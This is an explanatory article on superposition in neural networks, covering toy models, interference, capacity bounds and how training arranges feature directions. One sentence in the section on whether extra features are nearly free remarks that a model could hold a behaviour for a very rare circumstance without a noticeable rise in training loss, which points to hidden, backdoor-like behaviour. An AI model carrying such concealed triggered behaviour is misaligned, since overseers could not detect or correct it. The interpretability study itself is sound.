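# Superposition and the effective capacity of neural networks

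## What does it mean for a network to hold more features than dimensions?

Superposition is a way for a neural network to represent more features, or properties of its input, than it has dimensions. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, first proposed it to explain why single units often respond to several unrelated things. If a network can pack many rarely needed features into few dimensions, its effective capacity is larger than its number of units, and adding another such feature might use very little of that capacity. Whether this is true of large models is an open question.

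### Activations, features and interference

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is its activation vector, each entry is a neuron, and the number of entries, m, is the layer's width. The puzzle, as Levine describes it, is that a language model has thousands of dimensions per layer but seems to represent millions of distinct concepts.

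A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". It has a value, which is zero when the property is absent, and a firing rate p, the fraction of inputs on which the value is not zero. This definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), on which most later work builds, considers three definitions. It is written with one of them in mind, roughly that a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron, but it does not commit to that definition. Much of the theory avoids the problem by using artificial data in which the features are known in advance.

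Networks are usually assumed to represent features linearly. Under this linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a direction, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's value. With n features, values f₁ to fₙ and directions w₁ to wₙ, the activation is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ. The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is approximately "queen". The hypothesis probably doesn't hold for everything a network represents (some quantities seem to lie along curves), but superposition only requires it to hold for the features in question.

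Later layers can use a feature only if they can recover its value from the activation h. A map that does this is called a readout. The simplest readout takes the inner product of h with the feature's direction wᵢ. If all the directions are orthogonal unit vectors, this returns exactly fᵢ. But an m-dimensional space has at most m mutually orthogonal directions. With more than m features, some directions must overlap, and the readout of feature i returns fᵢ plus interference, which is the sum of fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) over every other active feature j.

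Levine illustrates this with five features in a plane, their directions 72° apart like the points of a pentagon. Suppose features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1. Reading along direction 1 gives 1.31 instead of 1, because cos 72° is 0.31. The readings for the three inactive features are −0.5, −0.5 and −1.62, so a readout that sets negative numbers to zero gets all three right. The errors are much worse for pairs that aren't adjacent. If features 1 and 3 are active, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for feature 2, which is inactive, is 0.62. Feature 2 would produce exactly the same activation if it were active alone with value 0.62. If values can vary continuously, no readout can tell the two inputs apart.

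The arrangement works when features are rarely active. If each of the five features fires independently on 1% of inputs, two or more fire together on about one input in a thousand. When only one fires, its two neighbours have readouts of 0.31, which a slightly higher threshold removes. This is why the theory concerns sparse features, where only k of the n are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states that a network must have far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features.

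*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of features as being in superposition if each one's direction overlaps with that of at least one other, and if a single readout recovers all of them to a chosen tolerance. Recovery is measured by R², the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The recovery condition is needed because a thousand directions can be drawn in a plane without giving a layer a thousand usable features.

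### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 otherwise. The layer has one dimension, so its activation is a single number h. The first feature has direction +1 and the second has direction −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. The readout estimates f₁ as the positive part of h and f₂ as the positive part of −h.

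| Which features fire | Probability at p = 0.01 | h | Readings of features 1 and 2 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9801 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Only feature 1 | 0.0099 | +1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Only feature 2 | 0.0099 | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

The readout is wrong only when both features fire, because they then cancel and it outputs zero for both. This happens with probability p² and adds one unit of squared error per feature, so the expected loss is 2p². One alternative is to store only the first feature and always output zero for the second. This is wrong whenever the second feature fires, so the expected loss is p. At p = 0.01, the expected loss is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, a factor of 50. In general the factor is 1/(2p), which grows without limit as the features get rarer. Of these two procedures, sharing has the lower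 expected loss whenever p is below one half.

This is slightly unfair to the alternative, as Shi and colleagues point out, because a readout that knows nothing about the second feature should guess its average value rather than zero. Guessing p brings the loss down from p to p(1 − p), or 0.0099 at p = 0.01, which barely changes the picture for rare features. It does move the break-even point from one half to one third. (If the shared code also gets its best possible guess for h = 0, it wins at every p except exactly one half, where the two tie.)

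The assumption of independence matters more than the choice of guess. The shared code's loss is twice the probability that both features fire, which equals p² only if they fire independently. The loss is zero for features that never occur together, but at p = 0.01 it rises to 0.02 for features that always do, because they cancel every time they fire. That is twice the loss from dropping one feature.

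The threshold is essential too. The best linear readout of the first feature, meaning a multiple of h plus a constant, is p + h/2. At p = 0.01, it gives 0.51 instead of 1 when the first feature fires alone, and −0.49 instead of 0 when the second fires alone. The linear readout therefore makes a large error every time either feature fires, while the thresholded readout makes one only when both fire at once. The linear readout's R² is exactly one half for every p, because each feature contributes half the variance of h. The thresholded readout's R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99% at p = 0.01.

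Summed over both features, the linear readout's loss is p(1 − p), the same as the loss from storing one feature and guessing the average of the other. Sharing a dimension therefore doesn't help a linear readout in this example. Elhage and colleagues state more generally that representing more features than there are dimensions never helps in a purely linear model.

Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear when a linear readout can reach the chosen tolerance and non-linear when only some other readout can. The two features above are in non-linear superposition for any tolerance stricter than one half. Researchers often test whether a trained network represents a property by fitting a linear readout, called a linear probe, and checking how well it performs. A mediocre score is weak evidence that the feature is missing, since a later layer with a ReLU may recover it from the same activation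 almost perfectly.

### Polysemantic neurons

Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, the observation that prompted it. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so it isn't picking up some subtle common element. Such neurons seem to be the norm in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%.

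If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, so superposition produces polysemantic neurons. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent "French" along the first neuron and "program code" along the second. If both directions are rotated by 45°, French text raises the activation of both neurons, while code raises one and lowers the other. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the two directions are still orthogonal, so the inner product with each direction recovers its feature exactly, without interference. Rotating back restores the original layout, and neither layout lets the layer represent more features than it has dimensions.

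The Alignment Forum post describes a layer of width 10,000 that represents only ten features, each spread across all its neurons. Every neuron might seem to respond to a confusing mix of features, but some rotation would align the ten features with ten axes. If the same layer represents a million features, no such rotation exists. According to the post, neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition if the network represents features non-linearly, or if it memorises its inputs in something like a dense binary code with no meaningful features. Shi and colleagues describe another cause of polysemantic neurons. In some small models with ample width for every feature, random initial weights happen to put two features on the same neuron, and training leaves them there.

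According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in real models comes from superposition. They guess that the share is substantial, but concede that they have no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity that arises without superposition in a real network. Polysemantic neurons are a reason to suspect that a layer holds more features than dimensions, but showing it requires counting more than m recoverable features.

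### Where the idea came from

The earliest version of this idea that Elhage and colleagues could find concerns words with several meanings. Many language systems give each word a single vector. Arora and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, showed that an ambiguous word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses, and that sparse coding can recover those senses. In 2020 Olah and colleagues used the name "superposition" for what they thought caused polysemantic neurons: a network spreads a feature over many neurons, presumably to fit more features into a limited number of them. At that stage it was a hypothesis about networks whose true features nobody knew. Elhage and colleagues then trained very small networks on artificial data with known sparse features, and found that the networks learned to represent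 them with overlapping directions. The underlying mathematics is older. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of features inside Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, remarks that superposition is arguably just compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) taken seriously as an account of neural networks.

### Width, parameters and bits

Whether superposition increases a network's capacity depends on what "capacity" means. Shi and colleagues separate seven quantities that the literature calls capacity or discusses under that name. Three resources matter for representing one more feature, and superposition directly saves only one of them.

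In the example above, one dimension holds two readable features, whereas features at right angles are limited to one per dimension. The count depends on the readout. It is two per dimension if the features are rare and the readout uses a threshold, but zero if the readout is linear and must recover, say, 95% of each feature's variance, because neither feature meets that requirement.

Parameters are the individual weights that training adjusts, and even a narrow layer can involve many of them. A linear map that reads n features out of m dimensions has n × m entries. For a million features in a layer of width 10,000, that would be ten billion weights if the network read out every feature explicitly. Computing new features from old ones also requires a minimum number of parameters, and this requirement can be much stricter than the one on width.

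Bits measure information, either how many situations an activation can distinguish or how much the weights can store. If each coordinate of an activation lies between −R and R, and the network can resolve steps of size δ, the m-dimensional layer has at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ distinguishable states. Changing the feature directions doesn't change this limit. In the example, the single dimension takes three values (−1, 0 and +1), but two features have four on-off patterns, so two patterns have to share a value. The code gives "neither" and "both" the same value, which is the right choice because both features are almost never on together.

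A feature that fires on 1% of inputs carries only about 0.081 bits of information per input, since it is nearly always off. Two such features carry 0.162 bits, of which the shared dimension conveys 0.160. A dimension that stores only one of them conveys 0.081. The apparent gain from superposition in this example therefore comes from using capacity that a dimension dedicated to one feature would leave idle on 99% of inputs, not from creating new capacity. This also suggests that once the features together carry as much information as the layer can distinguish, no arrangement of directions will make room for more.

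### Nearly free, or contested?

There are two conflicting readings of these results. On the first, a large model can take on one more set of rarely active features with almost no effect on anything else it does. Elhage and colleagues lean towards this reading. They observe that language models have information about people with only modest public profiles, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens (words or fragments of words), and conclude that superposition may effectively make models "much bigger". In the two-feature example with p = 10⁻⁶, the loss is 2 × 10⁻¹² if the features share a dimension and 10⁻⁶, half a million times larger, if one is dropped. If this reading holds for whole skills as well as single facts, a model could also have a behaviour for some very rare circumstance without a noticeable rise in its training loss.

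On the contested reading, all features share space, so adding one always takes some of it from the others. The same paper also supports this reading. In a small network with five features in two dimensions, making one feature fire more often pushed the others away from it, and making it fire less often let them move closer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes a position between the two readings, in which rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

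Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "contested" can mean two things. It can mean that a feature's direction overlaps with others, so that it isn't at right angles to all of them. This is a geometric property, and some overlap is unavoidable in a layer with more feature directions than dimensions. "Contested" can also mean that features compete, so that giving one more room makes the network worse at others. This is a claim about loss, and it can be true or false whatever the angles are.

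Two features that never fire together can point in exactly opposite directions, the greatest possible overlap short of coinciding, without harming each other. If a layer instead uses its only dimension for the first feature and drops the second, the features don't overlap, because the second has no direction. But they still compete as strongly as possible, because the second can get a clean dimension only if the first loses it.

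A popular measure conflates the two senses. It assigns each feature a fraction of a dimension: the fourth power of its direction's length, divided by the sum of its squared inner products with all the directions, including its own. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, each feature in an opposed pair scores ½, and the scores of all the represented features add up to at most m. These scores measure how much features overlap but not how much harm the overlap does, as Shi and colleagues also warn. In the one-dimensional example, storing one feature and dropping the other gives a total score of 1, and so does storing both as opposites, but the losses at p = 0.01 differ by a factor of 50. So although the total score is capped, one feature's gain need not be an equal loss for another.

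Both readings contain some truth even in that smallest case. With only the first feature stored, the readout recovers it perfectly. Adding the second makes the readout miss the first on one input in ten thousand. The features therefore compete for the space as well as overlap in it, but the loss is a hundredth of what the network would incur by ignoring the second feature. A layer in a language model is harder to judge, because each feature may overlap slightly with thousands of others, and the answer depends on how those small contributions add up.

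## How many features fit in one layer?

A layer of width m has at most m mutually orthogonal directions but exponentially many nearly orthogonal ones, so the number of available directions rarely limits it. The number of features it can usefully hold depends more on how many are active at once and on the readout used to recover them.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

The simplest way to find nearly orthogonal directions is to pick them at random. A coin flip sets each coordinate of each direction to +1/√m or −1/√m. Every direction then has length 1, and the overlap of two directions (their inner product) is a sum of m terms, each +1/m or −1/m. Most of these terms cancel. The overlap is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√m, which is 1/64 when m = 4,096.

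Large overlaps are rare. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, a given pair overlaps by more than μ with probability at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). There are about n²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is at most n²exp(−mμ²/2). When n is below exp(mμ²/4), this bound is less than 1, so some arrangement has no overlap above μ. With μ = 0.2 and m = 4,096, that allows 6 × 10¹⁷ directions. For a million random directions, there is a 99% chance that no two overlap by more than 0.126, which puts every angle between 82° and 98°.

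The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, is a more general form of the same fact. For any n points in a space of any dimension, there is a linear map into roughly (log n)/ε² dimensions that changes every distance between them by at most a fraction ε. If the points are the origin and the tips of n orthogonal unit vectors, the map keeps the vectors' lengths close to 1 and the angles between them close to 90°.

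The overlaps can't all be arbitrarily small, however. The Welch bound states that if n unit vectors lie in m < n dimensions, the largest overlap between them, ignoring sign, is at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

The proof uses the n × n matrix of inner products between all pairs of vectors, including each vector with itself. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to n. Because the vectors span at most m dimensions, at most m eigenvalues are non-zero, so the sum of their squares is at least n²/m, the value it takes when m of them equal n/m. This sum also equals the sum of the squares of all the matrix entries. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n²/m − n, spread over n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries. The average squared overlap is therefore at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), and the largest can't be smaller than the average.

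With a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound puts the lowest possible typical (root-mean-square) overlap at 0.01559. Random directions have a typical overlap of 1/64, or 0.01563, which is only about 0.2% higher. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) argue in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that closeness to the bound is therefore not a sign that training has found an efficient arrangement. Their version of the bound covers every linear readout scaled so that a feature of value 1 contributes 1 to its own reading. Under the best such readout, the mean squared interference of their random arrangements was at most 0.05% above the minimum. They also examined 40 matrices from released models, most of them the learned directions of sparse autoencoders (models trained to rewrite activations as sparse sums of many directions). All 40 had more interference than random arrangements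 of the same shape, at 0.55% to 20% above the minimum.

### Three directions in a plane

Small overlaps between pairs of directions don't guarantee that a readout can recover features from an activation, because the activation is a sum of several directions. The smallest example is three directions in a plane, 120° apart. Each pair has an inner product of −½. Its absolute value equals the Welch bound for n = 3 and m = 2, so no three directions in a plane can have a smaller maximum overlap.

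Suppose that feature values can't be negative and that only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the recovery is exact, as it is for any other positive value. But if all three features are active with equal values, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active. Shi and colleagues point out that no readout of any kind can distinguish these two inputs.

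*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* presents the same arrangement as a colour scheme, with red, green and blue as the three features. White, which needs all three at full strength, falls on the same point as black. If no colour may use more than two of the three, every point in the plane corresponds to exactly one colour, but the ReLU readout doesn't always recover that colour. With red at 1 and green at 0.4, the three readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the ReLU gives red as 0.8 and misses green. A readout that searches for a mixture of at most two colours matching the observed point recovers both values correctly, because only one such mixture exists.

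With the same feature directions, a ReLU is enough to read out one active feature, reading out two requires a search, and when three are active the information is lost.

### Reading every sparse input

For larger layers, researchers usually ask how wide a layer must be for a readout to recover every k-sparse input, meaning every input with at most k active features.

Compressed sensing shows how many features fit when the readout can run an optimisation procedure. Given an activation h, the procedure finds the combination of feature values that produces h and whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Minimising this sum favours combinations with few non-zero values and is computationally feasible, unlike searching through all possible sets of k features. With suitable feature directions, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough to recover every k-sparse input exactly.

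A standard sufficient condition for directions to be suitable is that any combination of up to 2k of them has nearly the length it would have if they were orthogonal. Near-orthogonality in pairs is not enough. The difference between two k-sparse inputs involves at most 2k features, so the condition keeps their activations apart. The three directions in the plane fail it for k = 2 because they add up to zero. Random directions satisfy it with high probability once the layer is wide enough. The formula can also be interpreted in terms of information, since specifying which k of n features are active takes roughly k log(n/k) units of information.

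A single layer of a network is unlikely to be able to run an optimisation procedure, because it can only take weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and pass each through a simple function. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) therefore separate the claim that activations are sums of feature directions from the claim that a linear readout can recover the feature values from those sums. Researchers often treat these as one claim. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng ask how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear readout to recover every value to within ε, for every k-sparse input with values between −1 and 1. The required width is at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k) and at most on the order of k² log n, so it grows nearly with the square of k.

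Their upper bound uses the random directions described above. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features together disturb any reading by at most k × ε/k = ε. Setting μ = ε/k in the earlier calculation gives a width of 4k²(log n)/ε². The k is squared because the bound requires every overlap to be small enough that k of them, all with the same sign, still total at most ε.

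The lower bound is harder, because it has to rule out every possible choice of feature directions and readout directions, including readouts that don't point along the features they read. The argument of Garg and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Let Mᵢⱼ be the amount that one unit of feature j adds to the reading of feature i. This n × n matrix has entries close to 1 on its diagonal, and its rank is at most m.
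2. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon states that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If m is too small, some off-diagonal entry must therefore be larger than ε/k.
3. One such entry isn't enough for a contradiction, so they apply the theorem to every subset of about n/(4k) features. Each subset must contain a pair in which one feature disturbs the other's reading by more than ε/k.
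4. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, implies that if every subset of that size contains such a pair, there must be a great many pairs. Some feature's reading is then open to disturbance from at least 2k others.
5. At least k of those 2k disturbances have the same sign. An input on which exactly those k features are active, each with value 1, pushes the reading off by more than ε.

Real networks are nonlinear, but the lower bound stays the same even when a threshold is applied to each reading, as long as k is less than √n. Garg and colleagues show this for features that are either on or off, requiring only that each feature's reading is above some threshold when the feature is on and below it otherwise. Applying a ReLU or any other increasing function to the readings doesn't help either. If some input without the feature gives a higher reading than some input with it, no such function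 can reverse that order. A threshold can remove small disturbances, as it did when two features shared one dimension, but in the worst case the disturbances are large enough to cross it.

Another of their results is that two feature directions can overlap heavily without causing interference. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's readout direction and another's feature direction. Their construction starts with nearly orthogonal feature directions and adds the same long vector to each, so that they all point almost the same way. It then adds a different long vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every readout direction. The readout still works because the two added vectors contribute almost nothing to any reading. The added vectors have to be long, because if all the feature and readout vectors have lengths close to 1, accurate readings force the feature directions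 to be nearly orthogonal.

### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

A hypothetical layer has m = 4,096 dimensions and n = 1,000,000 features, of which k = 50 are active at once, each with value 1. Ignoring constant factors and using natural logarithms, compressed sensing requires a width of about 50 × ln(20,000), or 500, which the layer easily exceeds. The worst-case guarantee for a linear readout requires about 50² × ln(1,000,000), or 35,000, which is far wider than the layer.

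The constants matter too. To keep every reading within one half of its true value, the construction with random directions needs 4k²(ln n)/ε² ≈ 553,000 dimensions, more than half the number needed to give each feature its own. The matching lower bound is about 6,300 dimensions times an unspecified constant, so the theorem doesn't settle whether some cleverly chosen arrangement could work with 4,096.

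If the directions in this layer are random and the 50 active features are a random selection, the overlaps that disturb a reading are positive or negative at random, with a standard deviation of 1/64, so they partly cancel. Their sum, the crosstalk, has a standard deviation of √50/64 ≈ 0.11. An inactive feature therefore has a reading of about 0 ± 0.11, and an active one about 1 ± 0.11.

With a threshold of 0.5, an inactive feature is falsely detected only if its crosstalk exceeds four and a half standard deviations, which happens about three times in a million. Almost a million features are inactive, so a typical input produces about three false alarms alongside its 50 correct detections. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces the false alarms to about 0.03 per input and adds about 0.006 missed features. The readout then classifies all one million features correctly on roughly 97% of inputs.

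A linear probe would not reveal this success, as in the two-feature example. If the features fire independently and equally often, the best linear readout explains an average of only m/n, or 0.4%, of each feature's variance. The crosstalk has a variance of 0.012, about 240 times the variance of a feature that is on for one input in 20,000 (0.00005). With the threshold at 0.6, the share of variance explained rises to more than 99.9%.

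### Typical inputs and worst cases

The same layer fails badly on some inputs. For any given feature, the 50 others, out of the million, whose directions overlap most with its own have an average overlap of about 0.064. If exactly those 50 are active, their overlaps add up because they all have the same sign, and the feature's reading is about 3.2 even though the feature is off. This is about three times its reading when it is the only active feature, so any threshold high enough to reject the false reading would also reject the real one.

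A worst-case guarantee has to cover all of the roughly 3 × 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 features from a million, though almost none of them come anywhere near the worst case. If k overlaps of size about √((log n)/m) all have the same sign, they total k√((log n)/m), and keeping that below a fixed tolerance takes a width m of order k² log n. When the signs are random, the total grows only with √k, and a width of order k log n is enough.

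*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves the latter statement with explicit constants. Suppose we choose any set of k features before drawing the directions at random, and there are no other sources of noise. Then all n readings are within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ if the width is at least (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ). Because the set is chosen first, the guarantee covers any one set of features, but not all sets at once for the same directions. It does imply that typical random directions work for all but a small fraction of sets. In the running example, with ε = ½ and δ = 1%, the formula gives a width of about 7,600, compared with 553,000 for the guarantee that covers every set.

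The bound is conservative, and Vompa also tested a sharper estimate that treats crosstalk as normally distributed, as the calculation above does. The simulations covered layers with 64 to 512 dimensions, 512 to 4,096 features and up to 24 features active at once, with 40,000 trials for each combination. The estimate was close to the observed failure rate where failures were rare. This supports using it here, although a layer with a million features is well outside the tested range.

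*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* finds a similar gap for a ReLU readout of features that are on or off. If each feature fires independently, and the directions are evenly spread with small overlaps, the readout identifies the active features with high probability for k up to order m/log n. If the readout must work for every set of k active features, the limit drops to order √m. The paper calculates the exact worst-case limit for arrangements in which every pair of directions overlaps by the Welch bound. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that limit would be 32 active features, if such an arrangement exists at this size, so even perfectly even spacing wouldn't raise the worst-case limit to 50.

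| Which inputs the readout must handle | Readout | Width needed, up to a constant factor | Value for n = 1,000,000 and k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every set of k active features | Optimisation procedure | k log(n/k) | about 500 |
| Every set of k active features | Linear, with or without a threshold | between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n | about 6,300 to 35,000 |
| Almost every set of k active features | Linear, with or without a threshold | k log n | about 700 |

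The average case is probably more relevant for ordinary text, since networks are trained to perform well on typical inputs. But the calculation assumes that the features' directions are unrelated to which features fire together, which may not be true in real text. For example, "Christmas" and "December" tend to appear together, and if the directions of such features overlap, their contributions to the reading of a third feature will often have the same sign. This could help or hurt, depending on which arrangement training finds.

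Networks may also be able to use more than linear readouts with a threshold. Vompa notes that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can in principle run iterative sparse-recovery procedures over several layers, which would let them use denser packings than any single layer could read. How far they do so is unknown.

### The number of features and the number active at once

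In every row of the table, the dependence on the number of features is only logarithmic, while the dependence on the number active at once is linear or nearly quadratic. The standard deviation of the crosstalk is √(k/m), which doesn't depend on n, so increasing the running example from one million features to two million, with 50 still active at once, leaves every reading as noisy as before. It only doubles the number of inactive features that might cross the threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, false alarms rise from about 0.03 to about 0.06 per input.

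Doubling the number of active features is far worse than doubling the total number. With one million features and k = 100, the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.11 to 0.16, and the same threshold produces about 60 false alarms per input. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the readout would then miss several active features. Restoring the original noise level would take twice the width, or 8,192 dimensions. The worst-case guarantee requires about four times the width for twice as many active features, but only 5% more for twice as many features in total.

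The width a layer needs therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many there are in total, although reading out more features takes more parameters. The average number of active features is the sum of all the firing rates. Ten million features that each fire on one input in 200,000 produce the same average crosstalk variance as one million that each fire on one input in 20,000, because in both cases an average of 50 features are active at once.

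## When does training make features share dimensions?

Even if a layer has room for extra features, training may not use it. The width calculations above assume directions chosen at random or by construction, but a network learns its directions by lowering its loss.

### A small network that has to compress

Elhage and colleagues studied this with a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list of n feature values, f₁ to fₙ. Each is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions w₁ to wₙ, compresses the values into an m-dimensional activation h = Wf. The network then uses the transpose of W to estimate feature i as ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ), where the bias bᵢ is learned along with W. The loss is the squared error of each estimate multiplied by the feature's importance, summed over all features. Importance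 represents how much a real network's performance would depend on the feature.

If the network gives a feature no direction, the bias can supply the feature's average value as a guess. If the feature has a direction, a slightly negative bias removes small false readings, though it also shrinks the true ones.

When a network has two dimensions for five features of differing importance, sparsity determines how many it represents. If the features are dense, the network gives the two most important ones orthogonal directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity (p = 0.2), it represents the four most important features as two opposed pairs at right angles to each other and drops the fifth. At 90% sparsity (p = 0.1), it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

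The pairs come first because the ReLU removes negative interference. As features get rarer, more of the loss comes from inputs with a single active feature, where only positive overlaps cause errors. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive overlaps, and m opposed pairs reach this limit. In a plane the limit is four, so a fifth feature causes some error even when only one feature is active.

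Larger versions behave similarly. A network with 20 features in five dimensions again represents one feature per dimension when the features are dense. As the features get rarer, the less important ones start to share dimensions, and the most important ones do so last. A network with 80 features in 20 dimensions shows much the same pattern at a larger scale.

### Dedicated, shared or dropped

Two features in one dimension are enough to show where the boundaries lie. Suppose that feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance I. There are three natural arrangements:

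| What the dimension holds | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Only feature 1 | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Only feature 2 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Both, in opposite directions | (1 + I)p²/6 |

If the network drops a feature and guesses its average, the mean squared error is the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4. If the two features share the dimension, errors occur only when both are active. Each estimate is then off by the smaller of the two values, so its squared error averages 1/6 in those cases.

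Sharing has the lowest loss when I lies between 2p/(4 − 5p) and its reciprocal. At p = 0.5, this range is narrow, from 0.67 to 1.5. It widens to 0.057 to 17.5 at p = 0.1, and to about 1/200 to 200 at p = 0.01. Outside the range, the more important feature gets a dedicated dimension and the other gets none. When p is above 4/7, sharing never has the lowest loss.

Elhage and colleagues compared the same three arrangements and also trained ten networks at each point of a grid, with I from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. Both approaches gave a phase diagram with sharp boundaries. At a boundary, two quite different arrangements have equal loss, so the best arrangement changes abruptly and a feature doesn't fade out gradually as its importance falls.

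The comparison covers only the arrangements someone thought to include. An exact calculation by Tom McGrath, cited by Shi and colleagues, found another arrangement in a version without biases. When both features are important and often active, their directions can point the same way, and the network outputs the average of the two values for each feature.

With three features in two dimensions, a new feature can get its own dimension without displacing either of the other two, because they can share the remaining dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The two that share a dimension lose some accuracy. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that increasing the width of larger models takes them from partial representation, where some features have no direction, to full representation.

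### Fractions of a dimension

When all features are equally important and equally rare, the trained arrangements are surprisingly regular. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 such features in 30 dimensions and varied the sparsity. The number of dimensions per represented feature didn't fall smoothly as features got rarer. It stayed near one half over a wide range of sparsity, because the features had formed opposed pairs. Individual features clustered at a few other fractions too:

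| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A network contains many of these shapes, each in its own subspace at right angles to the others, so features interfere only with others in the same shape. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how to arrange electrons on a sphere so that they stay far apart. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this orderly structure is at least partly a quirk of their model.

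The regularity also depends on the features being alike. *Toy Models of Superposition* started from a pentagon with p = 0.05 and made one feature progressively rarer. The other four moved towards it until, past a certain point, they formed two opposed pairs and the rare feature lost its direction entirely. This is probably because the benefit of storing a feature falls as it fires less often, while its neighbours cause false readings of it as often as before. So although rarity makes sharing dimensions less harmful when all features are equally rare, a feature much rarer than its neighbours may not be worth storing in a layer this small.

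### Why the fractions can't add up to more than m

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call a feature's fraction of a dimension, defined earlier, its capacity. In symbols:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

A dropped feature has zero capacity. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, Cᵢ is also the share of feature i's variance that a linear readout along wᵢ explains.

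A short proof that the capacities add up to at most m comes from Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*. It uses the m × m matrix F = WWᵀ:

1. The denominator of Cᵢ equals wᵢᵀFwᵢ.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (wᵢ·wᵢ)² is at most (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ). Dividing by the denominator shows that Cᵢ is at most wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ.
3. Summed over all features, wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ gives the trace of F⁻¹F, which is the m × m identity matrix. Its trace is m.

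(If the directions don't span all m dimensions, the same argument inside the subspace they do span gives a smaller total.)

For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the bound in step 2 is the share of feature i's variance that the best linear readout explains. The cap therefore limits linear readouts, which is why they explained only m/n of each feature's variance on average in the earlier example. It doesn't limit readouts with a threshold, as the opposed pair showed.

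Ivanov and colleagues also show that if the total equals m exactly, every feature direction must be an eigenvector of F, meaning that F stretches it without turning it. Directions with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, so the features split into groups that can't interfere with one another, and within each group the directions are spread evenly. If a group has N features of equal length in d dimensions, each has capacity d/N. This accounts for all the fractions in the table.

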